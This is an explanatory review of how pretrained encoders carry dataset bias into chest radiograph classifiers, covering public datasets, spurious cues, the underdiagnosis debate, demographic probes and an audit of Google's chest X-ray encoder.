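# Pretrained teacher networks and the transfer of dataset bias into medical imaging models

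## Pretrained teachers, dataset bias and how group differences are measured

Developers of models that read medical images usually start from a neural network already trained on other images, often from other hospitals or countries. This network is called the pretrained teacher, and the model for the clinical task is called the downstream model. The downstream model can retain what the teacher learned, including peculiarities of the teacher's images that do not hold for the new patients. This is called bias transfer. Most of the evidence on it comes from chest radiographs, which hospitals take in very large numbers and which are available in several large public collections.

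A hospital that wants to predict which of its COVID-19 patients will become severely ill might have about five hundred radiographs with a known outcome, which is very few for training a deep network with millions of adjustable numbers (its weights). In *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest X-ray Models using Less Data*, Chen, Nabulsi and colleagues (2022) first trained an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features, on 821,544 chest radiographs from India and the United States. Small classifiers on top of the features then needed only 528 radiographs to predict severe COVID-19 outcomes with an AUROC of 0.75, and only 45 to detect tuberculosis with an AUROC of 0.95. (AUROC measures how well a model ranks images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) *Deep learning of chest X-rays can predict mechanical ventilation outcome* describes a similar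 approach for COVID-19 patients in intensive care, using a feature extractor trained on 224,316 radiographs taken at Stanford.

So the hospital gets a usable classifier from five hundred labels, but the encoder was trained on images of other hospitals' patients. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) report that more than 700,000 of the radiographs used to train Chen and colleagues' encoder came from India. Google warns in the documentation for a later version, *CXR Foundation*, that the model may not generalise well to other countries, patient populations or equipment manufacturers.

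Pretraining is the training a network receives before it learns the clinical task. *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest Radiography Model Development* (Uddin and Sellergren, 2022) describes two stages of pretraining for this encoder, first on everyday images and then on radiographs. In the radiograph stage, the training procedure adjusted the weights so that two images with the same label (both normal or both abnormal) received similar features and two images with different labels received dissimilar ones. The labels were easy to obtain but noisy, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports.

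Cheap labels are useful in medical imaging because expert labels are expensive. Almost anyone can label a photograph of a dog, but a radiograph needs a specialist, and for rare diseases there are few images to label. Uddin and Sellergren also include under-represented populations among the cases where data are limited. The hospitals that most need an encoder trained elsewhere may therefore be the ones whose patients were missing from its training data.

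In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on four encoders and extrapolated the learning curves to estimate how many positive cases each would need to reach an AUROC of 0.90. For pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, the estimate was 2,545 with ResNet-50, pretrained only on everyday photographs. It was 104 with Rad-DINO, pretrained on medical images, and 8 with XraySigLIP, pretrained on radiographs paired with text. (Each positive case came with five negative ones, so 8 cases mean 48 images.) The curves are based on small training samples from a single Boston hospital, and medical pretraining did not always help. For a flattened diaphragm, the estimate was 412 cases with ResNet-50 and 13,228 with Rad-DINO. For a fractured clavicle, no estimate was below 170,000.

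### What a teacher supplies

A teacher can supply starting weights for a new model. The developer copies the pretrained network and continues training it on images from the new task. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining* started one network design from three sets of pretrained weights (learned from unlabelled everyday images, labelled everyday images, or labelled chest radiographs), then fine-tuned each version on six radiograph datasets.

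Developers with little data often retrain only part of a pretrained network. Kabak, Baran and Çil (2026), in *Application of deep learning methods*, had 500 radiographs from a hospital in Mardin, Türkiye, and used 350 for training. They took four networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and retrained only the last layers because they expected the full networks to overfit such a small sample. They judged this more defensible than training their own architecture from scratch. Their best network correctly classified 87.1% of the test images as pneumonia or normal, but the test set held just 75 images, all from the same hospital as the training images.

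In the most extreme case, developers freeze the encoder. Its weights stay fixed, each radiograph passes through it once, and a small classifier learns from the resulting list of numbers, called frozen features. The seven encoders in *From Embeddings to Accuracy* turn a radiograph into between 512 and 1,152 numbers. The classifier can be as simple as logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Freezing requires fewer labels and less computing time, and it can also work better. Uddin and Sellergren report that for tuberculosis and severe COVID-19, small classifiers on frozen features outperformed fine-tuning the whole network. Sometimes developers have no choice but to use frozen features. When Glocker and colleagues studied the Google encoder, outsiders could send in images and get features back, but the weights were private, so developers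 downstream could not retrain the encoder to remove its biases.

Finally, a teacher can supply its predictions. In knowledge distillation, a new network, the student, learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each image. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2006 on compressing large models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave it its present form. The probabilities carry more information than a label because they also show how likely the teacher rates each wrong answer. On a test of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, its errors fell to 74. In some variants, the student matches the teacher's internal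 features as well. The student can have a different architecture and need not contain any copy of the teacher's weights, even though much of its behaviour comes from the teacher.

Some encoders are trained with a method that includes a teacher. In DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), a student network learns to match a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. That teacher brings in no older dataset, so an encoder of this family counts as a pretrained teacher only when somebody reuses it for a later model. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024) introduces one such encoder, RAD-DINO, which was trained on 838,000 images.

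### Meanings of bias

Researchers use the word bias for several different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Under-representation means that a group makes up a smaller share of the training images than of the patients on whom the model will be used. A group's share of a dataset depends on which patients are counted. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that 56.2% of patients in CheXpert, the Stanford collection, are labelled White, 10.8% Asian and 4.8% Black, with race unknown for the other 28.2%. Glocker and colleagues drew a sample from CheXpert that includes only White, Asian and Black patients. White patients account for 78% of the scans in that sample and Black patients for 7%, according to a table in the 2022 preprint of their study.

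A spurious correlation is a link between an image feature and a label that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. The direction of the X-ray beam is a standard example. For patients who can stand, the beam usually enters from behind. The sickest patients are X-rayed in bed, with the beam entering from the front. If most pneumonia cases in a collection are bedside images, a network can score well by recognising the bedside view. To avoid this confounding, Kabak and colleagues kept only upright images with the beam entering from behind.

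A finished model has unequal error rates if it makes some kind of mistake more often for one group than for another. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built on RAD-DINO's features to detect pneumothorax, air around a collapsed lung. Among patients without the condition, it raised false alarms on 34 per 100 radiographs of Asian patients and 11 per 100 radiographs of Hispanic or Latino patients. But all the Hispanic or Latino patients in the test came from a hospital in Boston, and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the hospitals. Across the study's 117 chest radiograph models, the median gap between race groups was 21 false alarms per 100 radiographs of patients without the target condition when the hospitals were pooled, 12 within the Boston hospital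 and 6 within Stanford.

Error rates can differ between groups because of under-representation, a spurious correlation, or a difference in how ill the groups are when they arrive for an X-ray, so we cannot infer the cause from the error rates alone.

### Performance measures

A classifier gives each image a score and calls the image positive if the score is above a chosen threshold. A shared threshold is the same for all patients. Sensitivity is the proportion of images with the finding that the model calls positive, and the false positive rate is the proportion of images without the finding that it calls positive. The Youden J statistic is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that calls images positive equally often whether or not the finding is present.

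AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it, with ties counting as half.

The counts below are invented. Each group has 100 patients with the finding and 100 without, with one image each.

| Score | Group A, with finding | Group A, without | Group B, with finding | Group B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | 0 | 0 | 70 | 10 |
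| 0.50 to 0.74 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.25 to 0.49 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Below 0.25 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

With the shared threshold at 0.50, the model classifies 70 of the 100 patients with the finding in group A as positive, along with 10 of the 100 without it. Sensitivity is 0.70, the false positive rate is 0.10, and J is 0.60. In group B, the same threshold gives a sensitivity of (70 + 20)/100 = 0.90, a false positive rate of (10 + 30)/100 = 0.40, and a J of 0.50.

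The AUROC of group A comes from comparing every patient with the finding to every patient without it, 10,000 pairs in all. Scores in the same row are ties, and each tie counts as half. The 70 highest-scoring patients with the finding each score higher than 90 patients without it and tie with 10, which gives 70 × (90 + 5) = 6,650. The next 20 give 20 × (60 + 15) = 1,500, and the last 10 give 10 × 30 = 300. The sum is 8,450, so the AUROC is 0.845. Group B has the same counts one row higher, so its AUROC is also 0.845.

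The model ranks both groups equally well, but group B gets four times as many false alarms and group A has three times as many missed findings. Which group is worse off depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the hospital raised the threshold for group B to 0.75, the two groups would have identical error rates, without any retraining. Lotfinia and colleagues build their study on this distinction. Closing a gap in AUROC requires a better model, whereas a hospital can address a gap in error rates by adjusting the threshold. As the example shows, a gap in J is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

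Published error rates also depend on the chosen threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues set theirs so that the model detected 80% of the positive images in a validation set (images set aside for such choices). Glocker and colleagues set theirs to give a false positive rate of 20% over all patients. The meaning of an error also depends on which class is treated as positive. When Chavoshi, Newsome and Gichoya (2025) tested encoders on telling normal from abnormal radiographs, "normal" was the positive class, so a false positive was a missed abnormality.

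A group difference is the difference in one of these measures between two patient groups. With more than two groups, Lotfinia and colleagues subtract the lowest value from the highest. The result can never be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. In their pooled chest radiograph data, the median AUROC difference between race groups was 0.059, where chance alone would have given about 0.035. They estimated the chance level by resampling the test patients a thousand times, keeping each patient's images together because images of the same person are not independent. They also warn against taking a difference that is not significant as proof of equality.

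### Recurring datasets

Research in this area often uses the same five public collections, both as pretraining data and as test data. The table takes the size of CheXpert from Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, and the other sizes from Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*. The list of datasets in *CXR-LLaVA* gives Vietnam as the origin of VinDr-CXR. The attributes are those that Lotfinia and colleagues could compare, plus the additional CheXpert fields that Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) released in *CheXpert Plus*.

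| Dataset | Origin | Radiographs | Patients | Patient attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | United States (Stanford) | 224,316 | 65,240 | Age, sex, race, ethnicity, insurance, body mass index, need for an interpreter, whether deceased |
| MIMIC-CXR | United States (Boston) | 377,110 | More than 65,000 | Age, sex, race, insurance, through linked hospital records |
| ChestX-ray14 | United States (National Institutes of Health) | 112,120 | 30,805 | Age, sex |
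| PadChest | Spain (Alicante) | More than 160,000 | About 67,000 | Age, sex |
| VinDr-CXR | Vietnam (two hospitals) | 18,000 | No patient identifiers | Age, sex |

Two of the five collections include race, both from American hospitals, so their evidence about race is limited to patients in Boston and Stanford. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports that linking MIMIC-CXR to the hospital's clinical records gives sex and age for 94.6% of patients and race or ethnicity for 79.0%. The missing patients may differ from the others. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) describes the CheXpert race labels as coarse, self-reported categories that fold Hispanic ethnicity into the race groups.

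The disease labels may also be unreliable. Radiologists labeled the VinDr-CXR images by hand, but software extracted the CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 labels from written reports. Chambon and colleagues compared several sets of such labels for CheXpert with what two radiologists saw in the images of 154 cases. The best set reached an average F1 score of 0.44, where 1 means full agreement. Some of the "false positives" in a study that relies on these labels may therefore be correct classifications of mislabeled images.

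## How a dataset's origin shows in its chest radiographs

A neural network can identify, almost without error, which public collection a chest radiograph came from. This matters because the collections also differ in how ill their patients are, so recognising the hospital gives a network a clue to the diagnosis that fails at other hospitals. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* mentions models for COVID-19 and for pneumonia that had learned to recognise where an image came from instead of recognising the disease.

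### Naming the dataset

In 2011, Torralba and Efros mixed everyday photographs from several datasets and trained a classifier to name the source of each one. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, applied the same test to 100,000 frontal radiographs each from CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. To remove easy clues, they first gave all images the same file format, compression and size, and made sure no patient appeared in both the training and the test data. They then cropped each image tightly around the lungs and put black patches over the top two corners, where text markers and other artefacts tend to sit.

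ResNet-50, a widely used network design, still identified the correct dataset about 99% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Dack and Dai then removed more information from the images. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the four datasets, for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a series of patches.

| What the network received | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
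|---|---|---|
| Image cropped to the lungs | 99.3 | 95.4 |
| Lung and heart tissue only | 99.0 | 91.6 |
| Map of the organs, without tissue | 86.6 | 68.4 |
| Outlines of the organs | 88.6 | 61.3 |
| Cropped image, patches shuffled | 97.8 | Not tested |
| Cropped image, all pixels shuffled | 62.5 | Not tested |

Shuffling every pixel destroys all shapes and leaves only the mix of grey values, which was enough for a score of 62.5. Shrinking the cropped images to 32 by 32 pixels left the score at 93.7. Random blurring and changes of brightness during training barely lowered it either. Dack and Dai conclude that brightness and texture reveal which dataset an image comes from, and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant.

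The second half of that conclusion is hard to reconcile with the result for the outlines, which contain no tissue and still gave a score of 88.6. Framing and body position may explain some of this. On average, each lung filled 16 to 17% of the image in PadChest and 12 to 14% in the three American collections. The outlines may also carry traces of the software that drew them, since a segmentation network may make slightly different mistakes on each hospital's images.

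Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, used the same four collections but kept only images in which the X-ray beam enters from behind the patient. They too trained a classifier to identify each image's source, and it was almost perfectly accurate. The mix of upright and bedside images is therefore unlikely to fully explain how classifiers can identify the source.

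These experiments show that the image contains information about its source, but not that a network trained to detect disease uses it. Such a network will tend to learn the source only if the source helps to predict the labels.

### Patients and their diseases

Knowing an image's source helps a model predict a disease when the disease is more common in one collection than in another. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied large samples of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. The label "no finding", which stands for the absence of disease, applies to 9% of the images in the CheXpert sample and 31% in the MIMIC-CXR sample.

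If a developer pooled the two samples (310,325 images) to train a network to recognise normal radiographs, the network could reach an AUROC of 0.66 by learning only to tell Boston images from Stanford images and calling every Boston image normal. It would correctly flag 56,615 of the 67,531 normal images (84%) and wrongly flag 126,592 of the 242,794 others (52%). An encoder pretrained on normal and abnormal images from several hospitals, like that of Chen and colleagues, could learn the same shortcut if its sources differed in this way.

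Disease frequency also differs between groups of patients at the same hospital. In the CheXpert sample, 41% of the images of White patients and 33% of those of Black patients are labeled with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In MIMIC-CXR, the figures are 27% and 16%. Age may account for part of the difference, as Black patients in CheXpert are on average five to eight years younger than White and Asian patients. A network could improve its average performance by giving Black patients lower scores for effusion, including those who have one.

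Datasets may also omit whole populations. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites a review of articles published between 2015 and 2019, which found that American data for imaging models came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, and that 34 states contributed none. Selection within a hospital can be just as narrow. MIMIC-CXR is skewed towards patients in intensive care and the emergency department, according to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. A network trained on it learns from relatively few of the mildly ill patients who make up much of an ordinary hospital's caseload.

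The effect of a dataset's composition is difficult to measure by comparing existing datasets, because they differ in many other ways. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) instead varied the composition of a single dataset. They trained networks on ChestX-ray14 to detect 14 diseases, with images of women making up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training set. The total number of images stayed the same, and the male and female images contained equal numbers of cases of each disease, so neither size nor disease frequency could explain the results. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits.

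Networks trained on only one sex had a lower AUROC for the other. When one sex made up 25% of the training data, performance for that sex, averaged over all diseases, was still significantly lower than with balanced data. Networks trained on balanced data did about as well for each sex as networks trained on that sex alone, even though they had only half as many images of it. The results held for two other network designs and for CheXpert.

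These differences are in AUROC, so adjusting the classification threshold would not remove them. Larrazabal and colleagues attribute them to structural differences between male and female images. The experiment is weaker evidence about race or country, because anatomy may differ less between those groups and care may differ more.

### Views, equipment and devices

In MIMIC-CXR, 60.5% of the frontal images were taken at the bedside with portable machines, so a network trained on it could easily learn to use the bedside view as a sign of disease. At a hospital that X-rays most of its patients upright, such a network may underestimate the likelihood of disease in sick patients.

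Equipment can mislead a network in the same way. *Detection and prioritization of COVID-19 infected patients from CXR images* describes a dataset from several hospitals that differed in number of positive cases, patient sex and use of two X-ray technologies, computed and digital radiography. Computed radiography records the image on a plate that a scanner then reads, while digital radiography records it directly on a sensor. If the hospitals with more COVID-19 cases also use one technology more, that technology's typical image quality becomes a sign of COVID-19.

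Datasets also differ in how their images are processed after the examination. Rafferty and Rajan point out that the creators of public datasets shrink the images and adjust the contrast, each in their own way, before releasing them. Most datasets don't document these steps or the exposure settings, so a researcher who finds that a network recognises a dataset often can't tell whether the clue came from the patients, the machine or the export software.

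Medical devices are visible to the eye, which makes them easier to check. A chest drain lets air or fluid out of the chest, so a patient with a drain probably has, or recently had, a pneumothorax or an effusion. A network that detects drains will score well on pneumothorax in a hospital dataset, but the patients who most need the diagnosis don't have a drain yet. Rafferty and Rajan describe the same problem in MIMIC-CXR, where breathing tubes indicate severe illness, and in CheXpert, where pacemakers indicate chronic heart disease. The software that labels both datasets has a label for "support devices" alongside the diseases, so an encoder pretrained on the full set of labels is explicitly trained to detect tubes and lines.

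Technique and devices may also partly explain why networks can predict patients' self-reported race from a chest radiograph, which radiologists cannot do. William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) examined the role of technique, which hospitals can measure and partly control. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites Lotter's study for the finding that the view is a major contributor to race prediction. Lotter also found that mitigating the influence of such factors reduces underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of a model to miss disease more often in some groups than in others.

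In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for similar clues using AI models that compare two sets of radiographs and describe the differences in words. They trained a network to predict race, then compared the images it confidently classified as White with those it confidently classified as Asian. In the White set, more implanted catheter ports had their tips at one particular point near the heart, and breathing tubes often ended at the same height in the windpipe. Shen and colleagues attribute these differences to hospital practice rather than anatomy.

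Seven of the ten main features of the Asian set were normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs, while none of the White set's were. Shen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of underdiagnosis, but they had not balanced the images by disease, so the Asian patients may have been healthier. The descriptions are better treated as hypotheses to test than as results, because on test pairs with a known difference the system's first answer was right only 47% of the time.

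### Labels from reports

Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report on a patient with lymphoma and a fever who had an X-ray to check for pneumonia. The radiologist found no consolidation to suggest pneumonia, but the labelling software misread the negative mentions of the disease and recorded it as present. Two radiologists reviewed a sample of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert labels for Rafferty and Rajan and disagreed with a substantial number of them.

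Other errors arise because a report usually covers a whole examination, so the software gives the frontal and side images the same labels even if the finding is visible on only one. Radiologists also write that they "cannot exclude" a disease, and developers have to decide how to label these cases. Larrazabal and colleagues counted uncertain CheXpert labels as negative, whereas *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* leaves them out. Two encoders trained on the same images may therefore learn different definitions of a disease.

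Random labelling errors mostly make training less efficient. Systematic errors are worse because a network can learn them, and a test labelled by the same software will count those errors as correct. The labels also depend on the radiologists who wrote the reports. If they overlook disease more often in one group of patients, labelling software cannot recover what they missed.

### The dispute over underdiagnosis

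Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that networks miss disease more often in groups that already receive poorer care. They trained networks on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 separately, and on all three together. For each group they measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is how often a network predicted "no finding" for patients whose labels included a disease. They used the same threshold for all groups.

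In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. In ChestX-ray14, by contrast, the rate was highest among men and patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that this may be due to small numbers, or to the patient population of the research hospital that supplied the images, which admits only people with an illness under study there.

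The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that noise alone would have raised both kinds of error, so the networks must be selectively labeling these patients healthy. This is a good argument against noise, but the same pattern appears whenever one group's scores are shifted relative to a shared threshold, as with the invented groups A and B in the previous section.

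In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022), Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker objected that such a shift has several possible causes. The groups differ in age and in how common disease is. In CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 7% of White, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black women over 40, and to 15%, 14% and 21% of those under 40. A network that learns that younger patients are more often healthy will give them higher scores for "no finding", and at a shared threshold it will miss more of those who are ill. Signs of disease still mean the same thing in every group, so a developer can correct the problem by resampling the data or adjusting the thresholds.

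Mislabelling is harder to fix. If doctors underdiagnose one group, the same lung shadow is labelled as disease in some patients and as normal in others. Bernhardt and colleagues think relabelling the images is the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

They also point out that the test images came from the same hospitals as the training images, and their labels had the same flaws. Suppose that 100 patients in a group are ill and doctors recorded 20 of them as healthy. A network that copies the doctors' mistakes would appear to make no errors, while one that correctly detects all 100 cases would appear to make 20. Such a test can therefore make an unfair network look fair or a fair one look unfair. The labels are also unreliable for other reasons. On a subset of CheXpert, the software's "no finding" label reached an F1 score of only 0.76 against radiologists. Bernhardt and colleagues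 claim only that the experiment could not show whether the networks were fair.

The objection is weaker for the missed cases themselves. The underdiagnosis rate counts only patients whose labels include a disease, so cases that doctors overlooked cannot directly inflate it. If those labels are correct, the network has failed any sick patient it classifies as healthy, whatever the cause. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues similarly say that the rates should be equal even where disease frequency differs. They are also sceptical of separate thresholds for each group. Small groups have too few patients to set a threshold reliably, each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds, and the hospital would have to know each patient's race, which people do not always report consistently.

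Later work has settled part of the dispute. Glocker and colleagues, who include all three researchers who raised the objection, confirmed that error rates differ between groups in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They then resampled the test images to correct for differences in age, racial balance and disease frequency, which reduced the differences in error rates but did not eliminate them. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* states that the differences tend to disappear after such corrections, a stronger claim than Glocker and colleagues made. Lotter's result suggests that imaging technique also accounts for some of the gap.

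The pattern also extends beyond the 2021 networks. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports the same combination of more misses and fewer false alarms in a foundation model, a large pretrained encoder meant for many tasks. In MIMIC-CXR, the model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points.

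It is still unknown how much of the remaining gap comes from doctors' own underdiagnosis, because resampling changes which patients are in the test but not their labels. Finding out would require radiologists to reread the images, or a diagnosis that doesn't depend on the original report, such as a later CT scan. The role of pretraining is also unknown. Larrazabal et al. and Seyyed-Kalantari et al. started all their networks from ImageNet weights and did not compare other starting points, so their results can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of training on the radiographs.

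## What a pretrained encoder retains about patients

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest radiographs taken in Boston, at Stanford or at Emory University in Atlanta. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection they were trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from the other two. The researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one.

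The researchers ruled out most of the explanations they tested. Body mass index alone predicted race barely better than chance (AUROC 0.55), disease labels alone reached 0.61 at best, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks still predicted race from images labelled as normal, and from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Blanking out any one ninth of the image made little difference. Disease is harder to rule out as a partial explanation, because a network trained on data in which the race groups had the same mix of diseases reached an AUROC of only 0.75 for Black patients. Balancing a dataset often means discarding images, so a smaller training set may account for some of that drop.

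Gichoya and colleagues doubt that imaging technique explains their result, because the networks also predicted race within a single hospital and on images from a single type of machine. Lotter later found that the X-ray view contributes a good deal, which is compatible with these results because one hospital may X-ray some groups at the bedside more often than others. The explanation may also depend on the kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to those institutions.

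Training could adjust all of these networks' weights to predict race. An encoder trained for another purpose may keep less information about race. Gichoya and colleagues mention a conflicting result by Jabbour and colleagues, who trained a network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, retrained only its final layers on 1,296 radiographs from another institution, and predicted race with an AUROC of just 0.66. Retraining only the final layers is closer to what a hospital does when it reuses a pretrained encoder.

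### Probing frozen features

A probe is a small classifier trained on an encoder's frozen features, like the disease classifiers described earlier, but it predicts a patient attribute such as sex or race. Its AUROC on new patients is the usual measure of how much information about that attribute the encoder has kept.

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of Gichoya and colleagues' study, includes such a probe. The team trained a network to detect diseases in MIMIC-CXR, froze it, and replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race. The AUROC was 0.80 for Asian, 0.84 for White and 0.86 for Black patients. They called this highly concerning and inferred that disease models are likely to use racial cues in their decisions.

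Glocker and colleagues showed in 2023 that a disease classifier may ignore an attribute that a probe can recover from its features. Suppose an encoder gives each image two features, *a* and *b*, which are independent and have the same normal distribution centred on zero. Suppose also that patients are ill whenever *a* + *b* is positive and female whenever *a* − *b* is positive. A probe for sex would be perfect. But the disease classifier computes *a* + *b*, which is independent of *a* − *b*, so it makes no use of sex, and men and women receive the same spread of disease scores. A successful probe is therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses an attribute.

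They then probed four versions of the same network architecture for race on CheXpert. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

| What the network learned before the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases, from all CheXpert training patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Diseases, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
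| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs was never trained on radiographs, so it cannot have learned anything about race from them. Its features still capture enough detail in radiographs for a probe to predict race. An AUROC of 0.78 from a medical encoder is therefore not evidence that medical pretraining taught the encoder to represent race. A probe can recover some of the signal even from an untrained network's features.

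Glocker and colleagues also trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together, so its features had to encode all three. Its average AUROC for race was about 0.17 higher than that of a probe on the disease-only network. Its AUROC for the two main disease labels in CheXpert was 0.86, close to that of the disease-only network. They take this as a hint that race and sex add little to disease detection in this setting.

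At a shared threshold, the disease-only network wrongly assigned "no finding" to 20% of the images without that label, for both women and men. The combined network did so for 23% of these images of women and 18% of those of men. Because only two networks were compared, this shift may be chance variation in training, but an unchanged AUROC does not rule out that the extra information about sex affected the disease scores.

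*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* reports similar results from linear probes of three large general-purpose encoders on CheXpert. For RAD-DINO, the AUROC was 0.78 for race and 1.00 for sex. DINOv2, a general encoder with no special training in radiology, scored almost as high (0.76 and 0.98). BiomedCLIP, which learned from millions of scientific images and their captions, scored lowest (0.68 and 0.89). Attribute encoding does not simply increase with the amount of medical material in the pretraining data.

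*Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings* reports that classifiers can also predict insurance type from the features of BiomedCLIP and Google's encoder. An X-ray doesn't show a patient's insurance, so the classifiers must rely on traits correlated with it, presumably age and illness. Some of the signal for race could also come from correlated traits.

Doctors can't easily check by eye what an encoder retains about patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a test in which three radiologists with more than ten years' experience guessed patients' sex, age and race from 480 radiographs, with equal numbers from each group. A linear probe on a frozen foundation model did better than the radiologists.

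An encoder can retain an attribute even when one probe predicts it poorly. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, probed six encoders trained on radiographs and their reports. For MedCLIP, a linear probe predicted sex with an AUROC of only 0.59, while a small neural network reached 0.94 on the same features. For BioViL, the two probes predicted race with AUROCs of 0.45 and 0.70. When they plotted the images along the two directions in which the features varied most, they saw no pattern by sex, race or age, although the probes could predict all three.

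### The audit of Google's encoder

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* is the most detailed examination of what a pretrained teacher retains. In it, Glocker and three colleagues at Imperial College London audited Google's encoder from Chen and colleagues' study. The encoder was pretrained mostly on radiographs from India. The auditors used 127,118 CheXpert radiographs of 42,884 patients, with 76,205 for training, 12,673 for validation and 38,240 for testing. Their baseline was a DenseNet-121, a common network design, which started with weights learned on everyday photographs and was then trained in full on the same CheXpert training images.

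They examined whether the groups differed along the main directions of variation in the features, particularly those related to disease. They did not use a probe.

The auditors first resampled the test images to balance the groups, as Glocker and colleagues had done earlier. They then passed each image through both networks and applied principal component analysis to the features. This method finds the direction along which the images differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ next most, and so on. Each image gets a score along each of these directions, called modes. In a network trained to detect disease, the first few modes should separate the sick from the healthy. The auditors inspected the first four modes in a random set of 3,000 patients, 1,000 from each race group.

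For each mode, they compared the scores of two groups with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible score *x*, let *F*₁(*x*) and *F*₂(*x*) be the shares of the two groups that score *x* or less. The test statistic is the widest gap between the two:

*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

If 60% of women and 45% of men score below some value, and the gap is no wider at any other value, *D* is 0.15. The test detects any difference between the distributions, including a difference in spread when the averages are equal. It is sensitive enough that, with 1,000 patients in each group, a gap of about six percentage points is significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple tests. The auditors applied such a correction because they made many comparisons.

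The auditors compared four pairs of groups (women and men, White and Asian, Asian and Black, Black and White) on each of the first three modes, which mainly captured disease. Of these 12 comparisons, 10 showed significant differences in Google's encoder and 4 did in the baseline. The contrast was sharpest for sex, with significant differences on all three modes in Google's encoder and none in the baseline. The result held when the auditors kept only one image per patient.

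The first three modes also accounted for 53% of all variation in the baseline's features and 37% in those of Google's encoder. The auditors take this to mean that Google's encoder contains much more information unrelated to disease. They are probably right, but one would expect this difference between any general-purpose encoder and a network trained on the exact labels of the test.

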